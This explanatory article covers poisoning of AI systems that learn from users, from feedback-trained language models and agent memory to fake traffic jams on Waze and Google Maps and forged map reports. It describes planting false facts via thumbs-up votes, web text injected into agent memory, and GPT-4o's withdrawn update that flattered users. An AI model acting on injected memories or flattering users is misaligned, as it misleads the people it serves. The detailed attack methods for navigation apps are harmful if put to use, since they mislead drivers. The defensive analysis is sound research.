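# Poisoning AI systems that learn from their users: what fake traffic and forged map reports teach

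## How a system learns from its users, and how users can mislead it

Many AI systems keep changing after release because their makers repeatedly update them from their users' actions, ratings or conversations. This is called continual learning from users. Navigation apps, for example, work out traffic speeds from the phones of people on the road. Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train later versions of the model on them.

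Learning from users gives developers data from real people doing real tasks, which is hard to simulate. It also means that users supply the training data, and nearly anyone can become a user. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI models against hidden backdoors, calls such data "semi-public". An outsider cannot open the training set but can add to it by using the product.

### The learning loop

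The loop has six steps. The system collects data from users, turns the data into a signal, combines many users' signals, updates itself, is tested and is released again. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, runs an unusually fast version of this loop for its coding model, Composer. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, software on users' machines records how people respond to the model's work, and data pipelines turn billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into rewards. Cursor then calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs its test suites on the new version, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The whole process takes about five hours.

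Data collection is the stage most open to attackers, who can drive, type, vote or edit like any other user, or write a script to do it. Researchers have put fake traffic jams on Waze, Google's crowdsourced navigation app, using only emulated phones.

Turning behaviour into a signal takes interpretation, and an attacker can play to the interpretation. Feedback, in the sense that matters here, is anything a user does that the system treats as a judgement: a rating, an accepted edit, a "not there" vote on a map. It can also be plain conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on users' follow-up messages without any ratings. Their method takes an answer that the model has already given and recalculates how probable each token of it would have been if the model had seen the user's next message in advance. For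 a conversation x, an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … and a follow-up o, the signal for token yᵢ is

log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Training makes tokens with a negative score rarer and tokens with a positive score more common. If someone asked for a bare YES or NO, got a full sentence and complained, the surplus words score negative. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on every benchmark the team used. So a developer could remove the thumbs-up button altogether and users' messages could still steer the model. The team also found that irrelevant follow-ups do little to the signal, which is some comfort, though a deliberately misleading follow-up is not irrelevant.

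When the system combines signals from many users, an attacker gains influence by being counted more than once, or by picking a matter on which few other people contribute. The update usually runs on the company's own machines, where users can't reach it. In federated learning, however, phones compute changes to a shared model and send in those changes instead of the data, so a participant can submit a corrupted change directly. Someone with inside access could also swap the finished weights for poisoned ones. *AI Integrity* recommends protecting against such a swap by signing checkpoints, the saved versions of a model's weights, but signing doesn't help if the company itself trained the weights on bad data.

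Some of the tests meant to catch problems missed earlier rely partly on the same kind of user feedback that trained the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a small number of ChatGPT users try a candidate version and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage patterns.

Once an updated model is released, an attacker can see whether the attempt worked and try again in the next cycle. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) measures an attacker's strength by how many updates the attacker can poison, how much poison goes into each, and whether the poison pushes steadily in one direction or only adds noise. An attacker can poison only one update if a model is trained once and then frozen, but a patient attacker gets hundreds of chances a year if a product retrains several times a day.

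### What an update changes

How much harm bad data does depends a good deal on whether it changes a live estimate, a stored entry or a model's weights.

False data affects a live estimate, such as the speed of traffic on a road, only until that data expires or newer data replaces it. *Ghost Riders*, a study of Waze by Wang, Wang and colleagues, found that a false jam on an empty road stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if no other car came by. Once the combined speed returned to normal, the jam disappeared within two to five minutes. Nobody has to repair the map, so an attacker who wants a longer effect must keep sending false data.

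Stored entries, such as accident reports, business listings and the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, remain until they expire or someone removes them. Wang and colleagues found that a fake accident report on Waze lasted about 30 minutes, and that two "not there" votes in a row, with no "thanks" in between, deleted it. An agent's memory can last far longer. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described work by the security firm Forcepoint in which an agent stored hidden text from a web page as a "fact", then retrieved and relied on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

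Deleting a poisoned entry may not be enough if the system has already derived other entries from it. *SkillJack* (2026) examines agents that extract reusable skills from records of past work and store those skills separately. An operator who deletes a poisoned record may therefore leave behind the skill derived from it.

Weights are the hardest to correct because there is no entry to delete. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) contrasts changes to weights with corrections made in conversation. A correction in conversation can improve a model's next answer, but the improvement disappears when the correction drops out of the context, the text the model is working from. A change to shared weights reaches everyone who uses that version and lasts until later training overwrites it or the operator restores an earlier checkpoint.

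Restoring an earlier version of a model takes time, even for a large company. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it spent two days monitoring early use before it was sure of the problem, changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and then needed about 24 hours for the full rollback. A rollback also discards what the model has learned from honest users since the earlier version. To remove only some people's data, an operator can retrain from scratch or from a checkpoint, or try to adjust the weights to cancel the data's influence. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, retraining gives stronger guarantees but takes more computation. For either method, the operator must know which data to remove.

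### Poisoning, and two things that resemble it

Data poisoning means supplying false or crafted data to a system that learns from it, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. Indiscriminate poisoning, known technically as an availability attack, makes the system worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes behaviour on a chosen matter and leaves general performance intact, which makes it harder to notice. According to NIST, indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a chatbot model using only prompts and thumbs-up votes, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly moved.

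Any system that relies on the number of its users is open to the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many independent users. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the standard analysis. It examines peer-to-peer networks, which guard against a dishonest computer by storing copies of the same data on several others. That protection fails if those other computers are actually one machine using several names.

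A system that deals with strangers over a network has access only to identities, not to the machines or people behind them. Without a trusted authority to certify identities, the only direct way to show that two of them are distinct is to have both perform some task that one machine could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the challenges come at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and create unlimited false identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers does not help once the attacker controls enough of them to do the vouching. Douceur concludes that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

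Prompt injection is a different kind of attack from poisoning, although the same person might use both. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so a sentence planted in a web page or document can act as a command. The attack happens while the model is in use and doesn't change the model's weights. In the simplest case, it ends with the session. But when an agent saves the planted text to its memory, as in the Forcepoint case, the injection also poisons that memory.

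Honest feedback can also mislead a system. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

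Politeness can do similar damage. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every night on the day's attempts that users seemed to approve of. In one test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the model had done the job. A separate model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. In a simulated shop where users did know the outcome, an earlier version of the classifier counted it as success when customers politely gave up, and three of five models collapsed after the first night's training. The models were very small and the users were scripted, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the problem probably does, because users' reactions cannot reflect information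 they never had. Checking that every user is real would not filter out this mistaken approval.

### Three defences

Provenance is evidence of who or what a piece of data came from, and whether that source is real and distinct from others. A provenance check examines the source, not the content. In tests of agents with stored memories, *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that injected entries succeeded about 80% of the time without such a check and never with it, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. The check was less effective when the attacker could forge an entry's origin. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes another way to get past the check, called a Sybil attack on facts, in which one poisoned source plants matching records on several sites so that they seem to confirm one another.

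Robust aggregation combines many contributions by a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result. The simplest such rule is to take the median, since one absurd value can move an average by any amount but barely shifts the middle of the list. For one method of tuning language models on users' preferences, *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. With four times as many users, an attacker needs twice as many fakes, but only half as large a share of all users.

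Anomaly detection examines what users contribute and the pattern in which it arrives, and flags contributions or contributors that differ from the norm. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives as examples a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region and feedback that arrives at fixed intervals, as if from a script. The method works best against crude attacks. NIST notes that filters on training data do better when poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

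### Local share

Robust aggregation and anomaly detection both work less well where the system has little data. Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers on a navigation app and an attacker adds three fake cars, about 0.03% of the total. The attack's effect depends on the local share, which is the attacker's fraction of the data about one road, question or task. Say the fake cars report 10 mph on a road where real drivers do 40, and the app shows a jam below 20 mph. Wang and colleagues measured that threshold for local roads on Waze. They also inferred how Waze calculated a road's speed at the time. It multiplied the speed of the larger group, slow or fast, by that group's share of the cars, then added the average speed of all cars multiplied by the smaller group's share.

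| | Quiet road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Real cars at 40 mph | 2 | 40 |
| Fake cars at 10 mph | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker's local share | 60% | 7% |
| Plain average | 22 mph | 37.9 mph |
| Waze's inferred rule | 14.8 mph | 39.9 mph |
| Jam on the map under Waze's rule | Yes | No |

On the busy road, the rule works as robust aggregation should, and the fakes affect the result even less than they would in a plain average. On the quiet road, it does worse than a plain average, which would have stayed just above the threshold, because the rule favours the majority and the attacker's fakes are the majority there. A median would fail in the same way, with a result of 10 mph.

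The same thing happens in models with weights. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) targeted one small group of similar images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images. By adding 126 poisoned examples, they raised the error rate on that group to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. They also proved that some kinds of model, including those that classify an item by its nearest neighbours, are inherently vulnerable to such attacks. Anomaly detection is also difficult on the quiet road, because two real cars are a weak baseline for normal traffic. A provenance check does not depend on the number of honest drivers, so if the app could tell that the three fake cars were software, it could leave them out and show 40 mph.

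## Fake traffic jams on Waze and Google Maps

Navigation apps use the positions and speeds sent by phones to infer which roads are jammed and which route is quickest. Waze did not disclose how it did this, so the people who first faked traffic jams had to work it out by experiment. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes a simplified navigation system, built for a simulation, that shows the basic steps.

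Every car in their system sends its road and speed once a second. The server keeps the last five minutes of readings and moves that window forward every 30 seconds. It averages the speeds of all the cars on a road for each second, then averages those figures over the window. It divides the road's length by the resulting speed to get a travel time. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, then uses the travel times to pick the fastest route. Commercial apps also use past traffic patterns, and Google Maps predicts travel times with a neural network.

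A slow car counts for more than a fast one under this scheme because it stays on the road longer. A car doing 50 km/h crosses a 100-metre street in about seven seconds and sends seven readings, while a car crawling at half a metre a second sends 200. If those are the only two cars in the window, the server's estimate is below one metre a second, even though one of them drove straight through. This does little harm when drivers are honest, because a car that crawls for three minutes is usually forced to.

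The app routes drivers around a fake jam only when the jam makes their route appear slower than the next best one. An attacker can therefore divert traffic more easily where there is a good alternative nearby than where the detour is long.

### Fifteen bots on a campus road

In *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues at the Technion in Haifa report what they describe as the first Sybil attack on a navigation service that relies on its users. They ran the real Waze app on emulated Android phones, all on one 16-core machine, and gave each phone an invented GPS track around the university's campus. Registration required an email address, which Waze never checked, though deleting an account required passing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from software.

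Waze told users that their reports would gain influence as they rose in rank, so the team first had the bots drive around campus at ordinary speeds for several hours. It is unclear whether this affected the traffic estimates.

The team first placed groups of 5, 10 and 15 stationary bots on the target road. No jam appeared, even when they scattered the bots to look more like standing traffic. They thought Waze had treated the bots as drivers who had opened the app but not yet set off. A stationary phone is poor evidence of a jam because many stationary phones are in parked cars.

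They then had the bots move along the road at 15, 8 and finally 2 km/h, with short stops. This didn't work either. The campus is a low-speed zone where real drivers go slowly every day, and Waze seemed to mark a road as congested only when traffic was moving much more slowly than it had before. So the team first created a record of fast traffic by having fifteen bots drive the road repeatedly at 70 km/h for 20 minutes, and only then slowed them down. Waze now showed a jam, with traffic at 8 km/h, which stayed on the map for roughly 20 minutes after the bots had stopped.

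Comparing a road's current readings with its past ones is a simple kind of anomaly detection and a reasonable way to avoid false alarms. But both sets of readings came from the same unverified phones, so anyone who could fake the current readings could also fake the past ones. Twenty minutes of fast driving outweighed the habits of real drivers, which also suggests that Waze's baseline relied heavily on recent readings, at least on a minor road. A baseline built over weeks would probably have been much harder to shift.

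The false jam also changed the recommended route. Before the attack, Waze suggested a 1.5 km route that took three minutes. Afterwards it suggested a 1.6 km route that took four. The fake traffic only had to push the estimate for the first route past four minutes, which means an average speed below 22.5 km/h.

The team had tried to make the bots look human, with random gaps between their start times and a different movement pattern for each. Once the attack worked, they repeated it without these disguises, and the jam still appeared. They concluded that Waze made "no observable effort to differentiate human from machine behavior". They thought this might have been a wise choice, since a skilled attacker can imitate human driving. But their bots all connected from a small number of fixed internet addresses, and they said a simple look at the network traffic could have exposed them. Even a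 filter that stops only careless attackers would have stopped the attack as they ran it.

### One slow car in rural Texas

Wang and colleagues, then mostly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, first described their tests on Waze in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) and extended them in *Ghost Riders*. They tested three quiet roads in Texas, mostly between 3 and 5 in the morning, and found that a single slow virtual car could make Waze show a jam if no real user was around. The speed below which Waze showed congestion depended on the type of road.

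| Road type | Speed limit | Jam shown below |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 65 mph | 40 mph |
| Local | 45 mph | 20 mph |
| Residential | 25 mph | 15 mph |

The team got the same results on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia.

These fixed thresholds don't fit easily with what happened in Haifa. The Technion bots drove at 15 km/h or less, well under the residential threshold of 15 mph (24 km/h), but Waze showed no jam until the bots had raised the baseline. Waze may have compared speeds with a road's recent traffic when there was any, and otherwise with the speed limit. The Texas roads were nearly empty at that hour, while plenty of Waze users drove around the Technion campus. Waze may also have changed its method between the two sets of tests. Either way, the attack was easier on the empty road, where it took one car and no preparation.

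Wang and colleagues also checked whether honest drivers would clear a false jam. Three virtual cars drove slowly through an area and came back every ten minutes, while two others, standing in for honest drivers, passed at high speed just as often. The jam lasted the whole 50 minutes of the test.

A laptop could run only about ten emulators at once, so to test a larger attack the team replaced them with small scripts that sent Waze's server the same messages as the app. One ordinary server could then run 1,000 virtual cars with 2% of its processing power. The team sent all 1,000 along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour in the middle of the night. A fake jam appeared within five minutes and remained until the end. One car would have been enough to produce it, so the other 999 mainly tested Waze's defences. Waze accepted all 1,000 cars, even though they shared a single internet address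 and the road was deserted.

After press coverage in April 2016, Waze encoded the app's messages so that outsiders could no longer read them. The team worked out the encoding within a day. The change would not have affected the Technion attack, because those bots ran the real app. Waze also tightened its checks on accounts.

The false jams did not carry over to Google Maps, although Google owned Waze and already displayed its accident reports.

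### How Waze combined fast and slow cars

On a road with real traffic, fake slow cars have to compete with honest fast ones, and the outcome depends on how the app combines them. Wang and colleagues sent two groups of virtual cars past the same point at the same time, one slow and one fast, and varied the numbers in each. Waze displayed a road's speed only when it considered the road jammed, so in the first tests both groups stayed below the threshold, at 10 and 30 mph on the highway. The results matched the rule already applied to the quiet and busy roads, which can be written as:

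speed shown = (speed of larger group × cars in larger group + mean speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) / total cars

Suppose six fake cars report 10 mph on a highway where four real ones are doing 65. The mean speed of all ten is (6 × 10 + 4 × 65) / 10 = 32 mph. Waze's figure would be (10 × 6 + 32 × 4) / 10 = 18.8 mph. If there are four fake cars and six real ones instead, the mean is 43 mph and Waze's figure is (65 × 6 + 43 × 4) / 10 = 56.2 mph.

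| | 6 fake, 4 real | 4 fake, 6 real |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 32 mph | 43 mph |
| Waze's inferred rule | 18.8 mph | 56.2 mph |
| Minutes per mile at the plain mean | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Minutes per mile under Waze's rule | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The real cars need 0.9 minutes for each mile. Waze's rule cuts the false delay from about half a minute per mile to less than ten seconds when the fakes are in the minority, but more than doubles it, from one minute per mile to 2.3, when they are in the majority. With a majority of fakes, both averages would put the road's speed below the highway threshold of 40 mph, but the larger delay makes the app more likely to send people on a detour.

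If the smaller group makes up a share q of the cars, the formula gives its speed a weight of q² and the larger group's speed a weight of 1 − q². A 40% minority has 16% of the influence, and a 10% minority has 1%. This limits the effect of honest outliers, such as one driver going slowly while looking for an address. But the weights swap at an even split, so the fakes' influence jumps from about a quarter to about three quarters once they outnumber the real cars. With four real cars at 65 mph, three fakes at 10 mph leave Waze's figure at 54.9 mph, and five reduce it to 20.9 mph.

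Wang and colleagues confirmed that the formula still worked when the fast cars drove at 65 mph and the slow ones outnumbered them. They could not observe a case like the 56.2 mph one because Waze did not display speeds for free-flowing roads, so that figure is extrapolated from the pattern they saw at lower speeds. The formula is an outsider's reconstruction of how Waze worked about a decade ago, and the company may well have replaced it since.

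### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, got the idea for his fake traffic jam at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge jam around him though there was hardly a car nearby. The app had counted the crowd's slow-moving phones as slow cars. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert said he decided he could do without the people and just use the phones.

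The artist Simon Weckert spent more than a year borrowing and renting 99 phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account. He pulled them through Berlin in a red handcart, including past Google's offices, with navigation running on all of them, and the streets on Google Maps turned from green to red. According to The Next Web, he did this in the summer of 2019 and revealed it in February 2020, for the fifteenth birthday of Google Maps.

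The Technion and Santa Barbara teams had faked both the phones and their positions, but Weckert used real phones that reported their true positions and speeds. All 99 would therefore have passed the check that Ben Sinai and colleagues had proposed for Waze, which compares each phone's reported position with the location of the mobile phone mast carrying its signal. The only false element was the assumption that each phone belonged to a separate driver in a separate car, when all the reports came from a single source, the cart. Google can't simply discard phones that move together, though, because phones on a bus do that too.

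Weckert also noticed two limits, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), which drew on an interview he gave to a German newspaper. Google Maps showed no jam if the cart stopped, much as Waze had ignored the parked bots in Haifa. The map also went back to showing normal traffic if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed.

The second observation is hard to square with any rule that goes by the number of phones. Take 99 phones at a walking pace of 4 km/h and one car at 50. The plain mean is about 4.5 km/h, and Waze's formula would give almost exactly 4. Google Maps must have handled the evidence differently. It may have recognised that the phones were travelling together and counted them as one or a few vehicles. Or it may have treated one fast car as near proof of an open road, on the grounds that people go slowly for all sorts of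 reasons but nobody drives at full speed through a jam. (Motorcycles can sometimes slip through one, and Google said at the time that it could tell them from cars in some regions.)

A rule that marks a road as clear whenever at least one car is moving fast would protect a quiet street far better than a majority vote, because one honest driver could outweigh any number of fake slow cars. However, one fake fast car could also hide a real jam.

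The evidence here is thinner than for the two academic attacks, consisting of a video and Weckert's own account. He made no trial runs, and he kept the date secret in case Google took action against the accounts on the phones. Still, a senior software engineer on Google Maps wrote publicly that he believed the stunt was possible, and other people reportedly repeated it, in one case with as few as 20 phones. Google's official reply was that it enjoyed seeing people use its maps creatively, "whether via car or cart or camel".

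### What a false jam does to other drivers

Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) opened a paper with Weckert's cart and called this type of attack "road traffic poisoning". In 2022 Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, of KTH in Stockholm, published a Sybil attack on Google Maps that needed no cart, with the subtitle "How to Forge the Image of City Life". Their later paper, *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification* (2024), explains that emulated phones placed in an area can make an app overstate how popular a place is, as well as misreport road conditions. According to the paper, such attacks are powerful partly because these systems usually give every participant's contributions equal weight. Söderhäll and colleagues count the 2022 attack among those that misled commercial traffic estimates remotely.

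None of these experiments measured the harm to ordinary drivers. Wang and colleagues scanned the area for real Waze users throughout their tests to avoid affecting them, and abandoned two tests when someone came near. As a result, the best-controlled tests on the real app took place on empty roads, which are the easiest to attack.

Söderhäll and colleagues studied busier roads by simulating 24 hours of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 187,500 vehicles. Half of the vehicles used the navigation system described at the start of this section. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to divert a single driver. On three roads with no other users, one fake car was always enough if it went slowly enough. On three stretches with real users, the attacker needed 4, 6 and 12 fake cars.

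The researchers then ran 54 attacks on larger groups of drivers, varying the roads, the time of day and the length of the attack. On average, fake users made up only about 3% of the system's users but 76% of those on the targeted roads, so a defence that monitored only the city-wide total would have detected very little.

Drivers diverted by the attack took 20% longer on average over the part of their journey that the attack changed. A stretch that went from five minutes to six would count as a 20% increase, however long the rest of the trip was. The average excludes drivers who stayed on the targeted roads, for whom the researchers found no clear trend. In a few of the morning attacks, diverted drivers lost less time than before, because the detour let them drive closer to their ideal speed. Attacks were more consistently harmful when they hit several main routes at once, which left drivers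 with worse alternatives.

The simulation also revealed a feedback loop in which the app's advice changes the data it learns from next. As drivers avoid the false jam, they stop sending the readings that would have corrected it, and the attacker can keep it going with fewer fake cars. In one hour-long evening attack, the road that lost the most traffic had 302 fewer users than normal, while the road that gained the most had 110 more. Some detours could not carry the extra traffic, so a false jam on one road led to real delays on others.

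The simulated system was easier to fool than a commercial one should be, because it had no record of past traffic, didn't filter out suspicious readings, and took plain averages. Söderhäll and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, commercial navigation apps had not adopted any of the Sybil defences proposed by researchers. They were judging from outside the companies, though, and Weckert's experience with the passing car suggests that Google Maps had at least some protection, whether or not Google designed it for that purpose.

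One way to limit the damage is to check phone data against the actual traffic. *Digital Eyes on the Road*, by Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (August 2026), compared traffic levels derived from GPS with images from more than 200 street cameras in Manhattan. When the researchers added false congestion to the GPS data, their system detected 91.5% of moderate attacks and about 99% of stronger ones. A camera could also have caught Weckert by showing a man with a cart on an otherwise empty street. Where there is no camera, the system relies on nearby intersections, which works in a city as densely covered as New York but would not help on a rural highway in Texas. Wang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which phones confirm that they have been near one another.

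### Fake traffic outside experiments

Researchers or an artist created all of the false jams described above, but people fake their locations for money in related services. Wang and colleagues point to "ghost drivers" on Uber, who invented rides to collect bonuses, and Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) report that false positions have led to large-scale scams in location-based apps. These frauds also rely on unverified positions, but they cheat a company or a passenger rather than corrupt a shared map.

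Ben Sinai and colleagues suggest that someone might fake traffic to keep customers away from a business, steer drivers off a toll road or clear a route for their own use. The lack of a well-documented case is only weak evidence that nobody does this. Drivers who detour around a false jam never see that the original road was clear, and the jam has usually gone from the map within half an hour. Waze and Google have the records that might reveal an attack.

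## Forged road reports and fake businesses on maps

Waze infers traffic speeds from moving phones, but it depends on drivers to report crashes, closed roads, objects in the road and police cars. A driver picks a category and can add a note or a photo. When the Technion team tested the reporting feature for *Exploiting Social Navigation*, anyone could file a report without registering, and it appeared immediately on nearby users' maps.

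Waze left the checking to the next drivers along, who could say "thanks" for a report or mark it "not there" as they approached. A report expired after 20 to 30 minutes if nobody confirmed it. This is sensible for road hazards, because a crash warning is of little use if a moderator takes an hour to approve it.

### Votes and a timer

Wang and colleagues tested fake events at more than 50 places on empty roads. A single emulated phone could create any type of event Waze supported, anywhere on the map. With several accounts, one could file a false report and the others could confirm it, which kept it on display past its normal expiry. The same accounts could also look for true reports and get them removed by voting against them.

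Waze deleted a report after two consecutive "not there" votes. This rule removed false reports more readily than a majority vote would have. Suppose the votes on a fake crash arrive in random order, and a fraction p of them are "not there" votes from honest drivers, while the rest are "thanks" votes from the attacker. Waze would then delete the report after an average of (1 + p)/p² votes.

| Honest drivers' share of the votes | Average number of votes before the fake crash disappears |
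|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 110 |

An attacker with 75% of the votes would win any majority vote, but Waze's rule would still remove the fake crash after about 20 votes. Collecting that many votes might take minutes on a busy road and all night on a nearly empty one.

But the rule gave true reports little protection, because an attacker could choose when to vote. Two false "not there" votes in quick succession would delete a true report, however many drivers had already confirmed it. Deleting a true report is arguably worse than showing a false one, because a driver who slows down for an imaginary crash loses a few seconds, while one who gets no warning of a real crash may run into it.

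Waze may have changed the rule since. According to the current Waze help page *Report police sightings*, how long a report stays on the map depends on how many drivers react to it, and a "not there" vote shortens that time. Waze also blocks accounts it flags for excessive reporting, for 24 hours the first time, seven days the second and 30 days the third. In 2014 it already limited how often an account could report, but an attacker could get round the limit by switching accounts, and the first account's reports stayed on the map.

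False reports affected traffic less directly than false jams did. In the Technion tests, Waze did not route drivers around a reported obstacle, and even a report of a traffic jam only put a notice on the map. Drivers might still slow down or choose another road when they saw several warnings in a row. The team did not test false road closures, which could have changed routes, because they thought the risk to real drivers was too great.

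Unlike the fake jams, Wang and colleagues' fake reports of accidents, construction sites and objects on the road also appeared on Google Maps, which did not check them. According to Alvi's *How Do GPS Apps Like Google Maps Know When There's Police Ahead?* (2026), Google Maps still uses police sightings from Waze, and other users help confirm whether the sightings are current.

### Residents and police officers

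Ordinary users have forged reports too. *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war* (Hendrix, 2016), a Washington Post story, describes how Timothy Connor's quiet street in Takoma Park, Maryland, gained several hundred cars an hour after nearby roadworks sent drivers looking for a shortcut. Connor began filing false reports on Waze every rush hour. He had read about people doing this around Los Angeles, where neighbours sometimes filed the same false report together to make it more believable. The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the story under the heading *Waze Data Poisoning*.

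Connor said in the NZ Herald's version of the story that the reports "didn't do much", and within two weeks they stopped appearing on the map. Waze's head of communications, Julie Mossler, said that if someone invents an accident, the next ten people will report that it isn't there. The company also said that it could tell when a user wasn't moving, and that it suspended people it suspected of tampering. Drivers could also expose a fake without voting on it. According to Android Authority, Google said of an earlier campaign in Los Angeles that Waze automatically removed a report of a major incident if several other drivers went through the area.

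The residents were attacking under nearly the worst possible conditions, because so many passing drivers could contradict them. Connor once counted a car every two seconds, which is 1,800 an hour. If one in a hundred of those drivers used Waze and voted, two "not there" votes would arrive within about seven minutes. On a lane with two cars a night, hardly anyone would have contradicted Connor, but there would have been no traffic to divert. Traffic on the residents' street eased when the roadworks ended but remained three or four times heavier than before. Portland, Oregon, had more success when it put real barrels on a street that had become a shortcut. The apps soon stopped sending drivers there.

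Reports of police officers misleading the app vary in quality. In early 2015 a Miami television station reported that hundreds of officers had downloaded Waze to fill it with false information. Naked Security's *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* gives reasons for doubt. The city's police department denied this, and Waze said that the number of police alerts in Miami was normal. The station's source was a police union official. According to the station's reporter, the union had told officers to download the app, but it was unclear whether it had also told them to file false reports. A normal citywide total doesn't rule out a few false sightings on particular roads, but it is evidence against a campaign by hundreds of officers.

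The traffic police in Surrey, England, were more open about it. LBC's *Police accused of 'lying' and 'creating phantom units' on sat nav app* (2022) quotes a tweet in which they denied, with a winking emoji, dropping police markers on Waze at random points on their patrols. In the same tweet, they called the markers an easy way to slow drivers down. When people accused them of lying, they replied that the alerts were "technically not false", since an officer had been at that spot at that moment. In their own test, the tactic worked for around 10 to 20 minutes. Waze's UK manager said the police feature was there to promote road safety, and that alerts disappeared if drivers did not verify them.

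Passing drivers can't easily tell whether a police report is false, because the police car may have just left or be parked out of sight. Waze has a category for hidden police. A false police report may therefore last until it expires, whereas drivers would quickly vote to remove a false crash report because they can see there is no crash.

In February 2026, a video appeared to show an officer in a patrol car telling Waze that the police ahead had gone. Wilson, in *Police Officer Opens Waze. Then He Changes The Warnings About Traffic Cops*, concludes from Waze's public information that one vote would not remove the alert for everyone else. In March there were reports of a police department adding its own markers to a stretch of road, according to deCourville (2026), in *The 5 Biggest Issues With Waze's Police Sighting Feature*. DeCourville also warns that Waze's information is less reliable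 in areas with few active users, where the fewest people would vote on a lone officer's marker.

### When old reports stopped expiring

In October 2026, a software fault in Google Maps gave an idea of how much these systems rely on the timer that clears old reports. Google Maps normally asks users to confirm a hazard and clears the report if nobody does, but for some reason, though not because of an attack, it had stopped clearing them. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes expired reports staying on the map for hours or even days in Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and other places in the American Midwest.

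The number of reports on a map is roughly the rate at which people file them multiplied by how long each one lasts. If drivers in a town file ten an hour and each lasts half an hour, the map shows about five. If each lasts a day, it shows 240, nearly all of them out of date. It is unclear whether drivers' votes had also stopped counting or too few people voted, but voting alone did not keep outdated reports off the map. A forged report affected by the fault would have stayed up for days instead of half an hour.

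### A postcard as proof of a business

A timer doesn't help with business listings, because shops normally stay in one place. Google therefore tries to check a new business before it appears on the map. In *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, Huang, Grundman and colleagues (2017) studied how well these checks worked. The team, from Google and the University of California, San Diego, analysed more than 100,000 listings that had appeared on Google Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google later suspended for abuse.

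Most of the fraud in the study worked in one of two ways. Fake locksmiths, the largest group at about a quarter of the listings, quoted a low price by phone and demanded a much higher one after doing the work. The restaurants and hotels were usually real, but fraudsters took over their listings and sent customers through a booking site the fraudsters ran, which charged a commission.

To register a new business, the owner gave an address, and Google mailed a card there with a PIN to enter online. An automatic or human reviewer then examined the listing. Google stopped 84.7% of the abusive registrations it identified before any user saw them. The other 15.3% came to more than 100,000 listings, so there must have been over 650,000 abusive attempts in 16 months.

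The postcard proved only that someone could collect mail at an address. Fraudsters rented mailboxes at UPS stores and used the same address for tens or hundreds of listings. They then exploited rules meant to help honest owners, who didn't need a second postcard to move a business within its postcode or correct an address that Google's software couldn't read. In the United States, 67% of the abusive listings changed postcode after registration, compared with 9% of active ones. One locksmith received a postcard in White Plains, New York, and then claimed an address in Yadkinville, North Carolina. The PIN on the postcard worked for anyone who had it, so fraudsters took over hotel and restaurant listings by phoning the business that had received the postcard and tricking someone into reading out the PIN.

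Google couldn't simply ban shared addresses, because lawyers and accountants often work in the same building. About two thirds of the listings at addresses with 11 to 100 businesses were legitimate, but nearly all of the listings at addresses with more than 100 were abusive.

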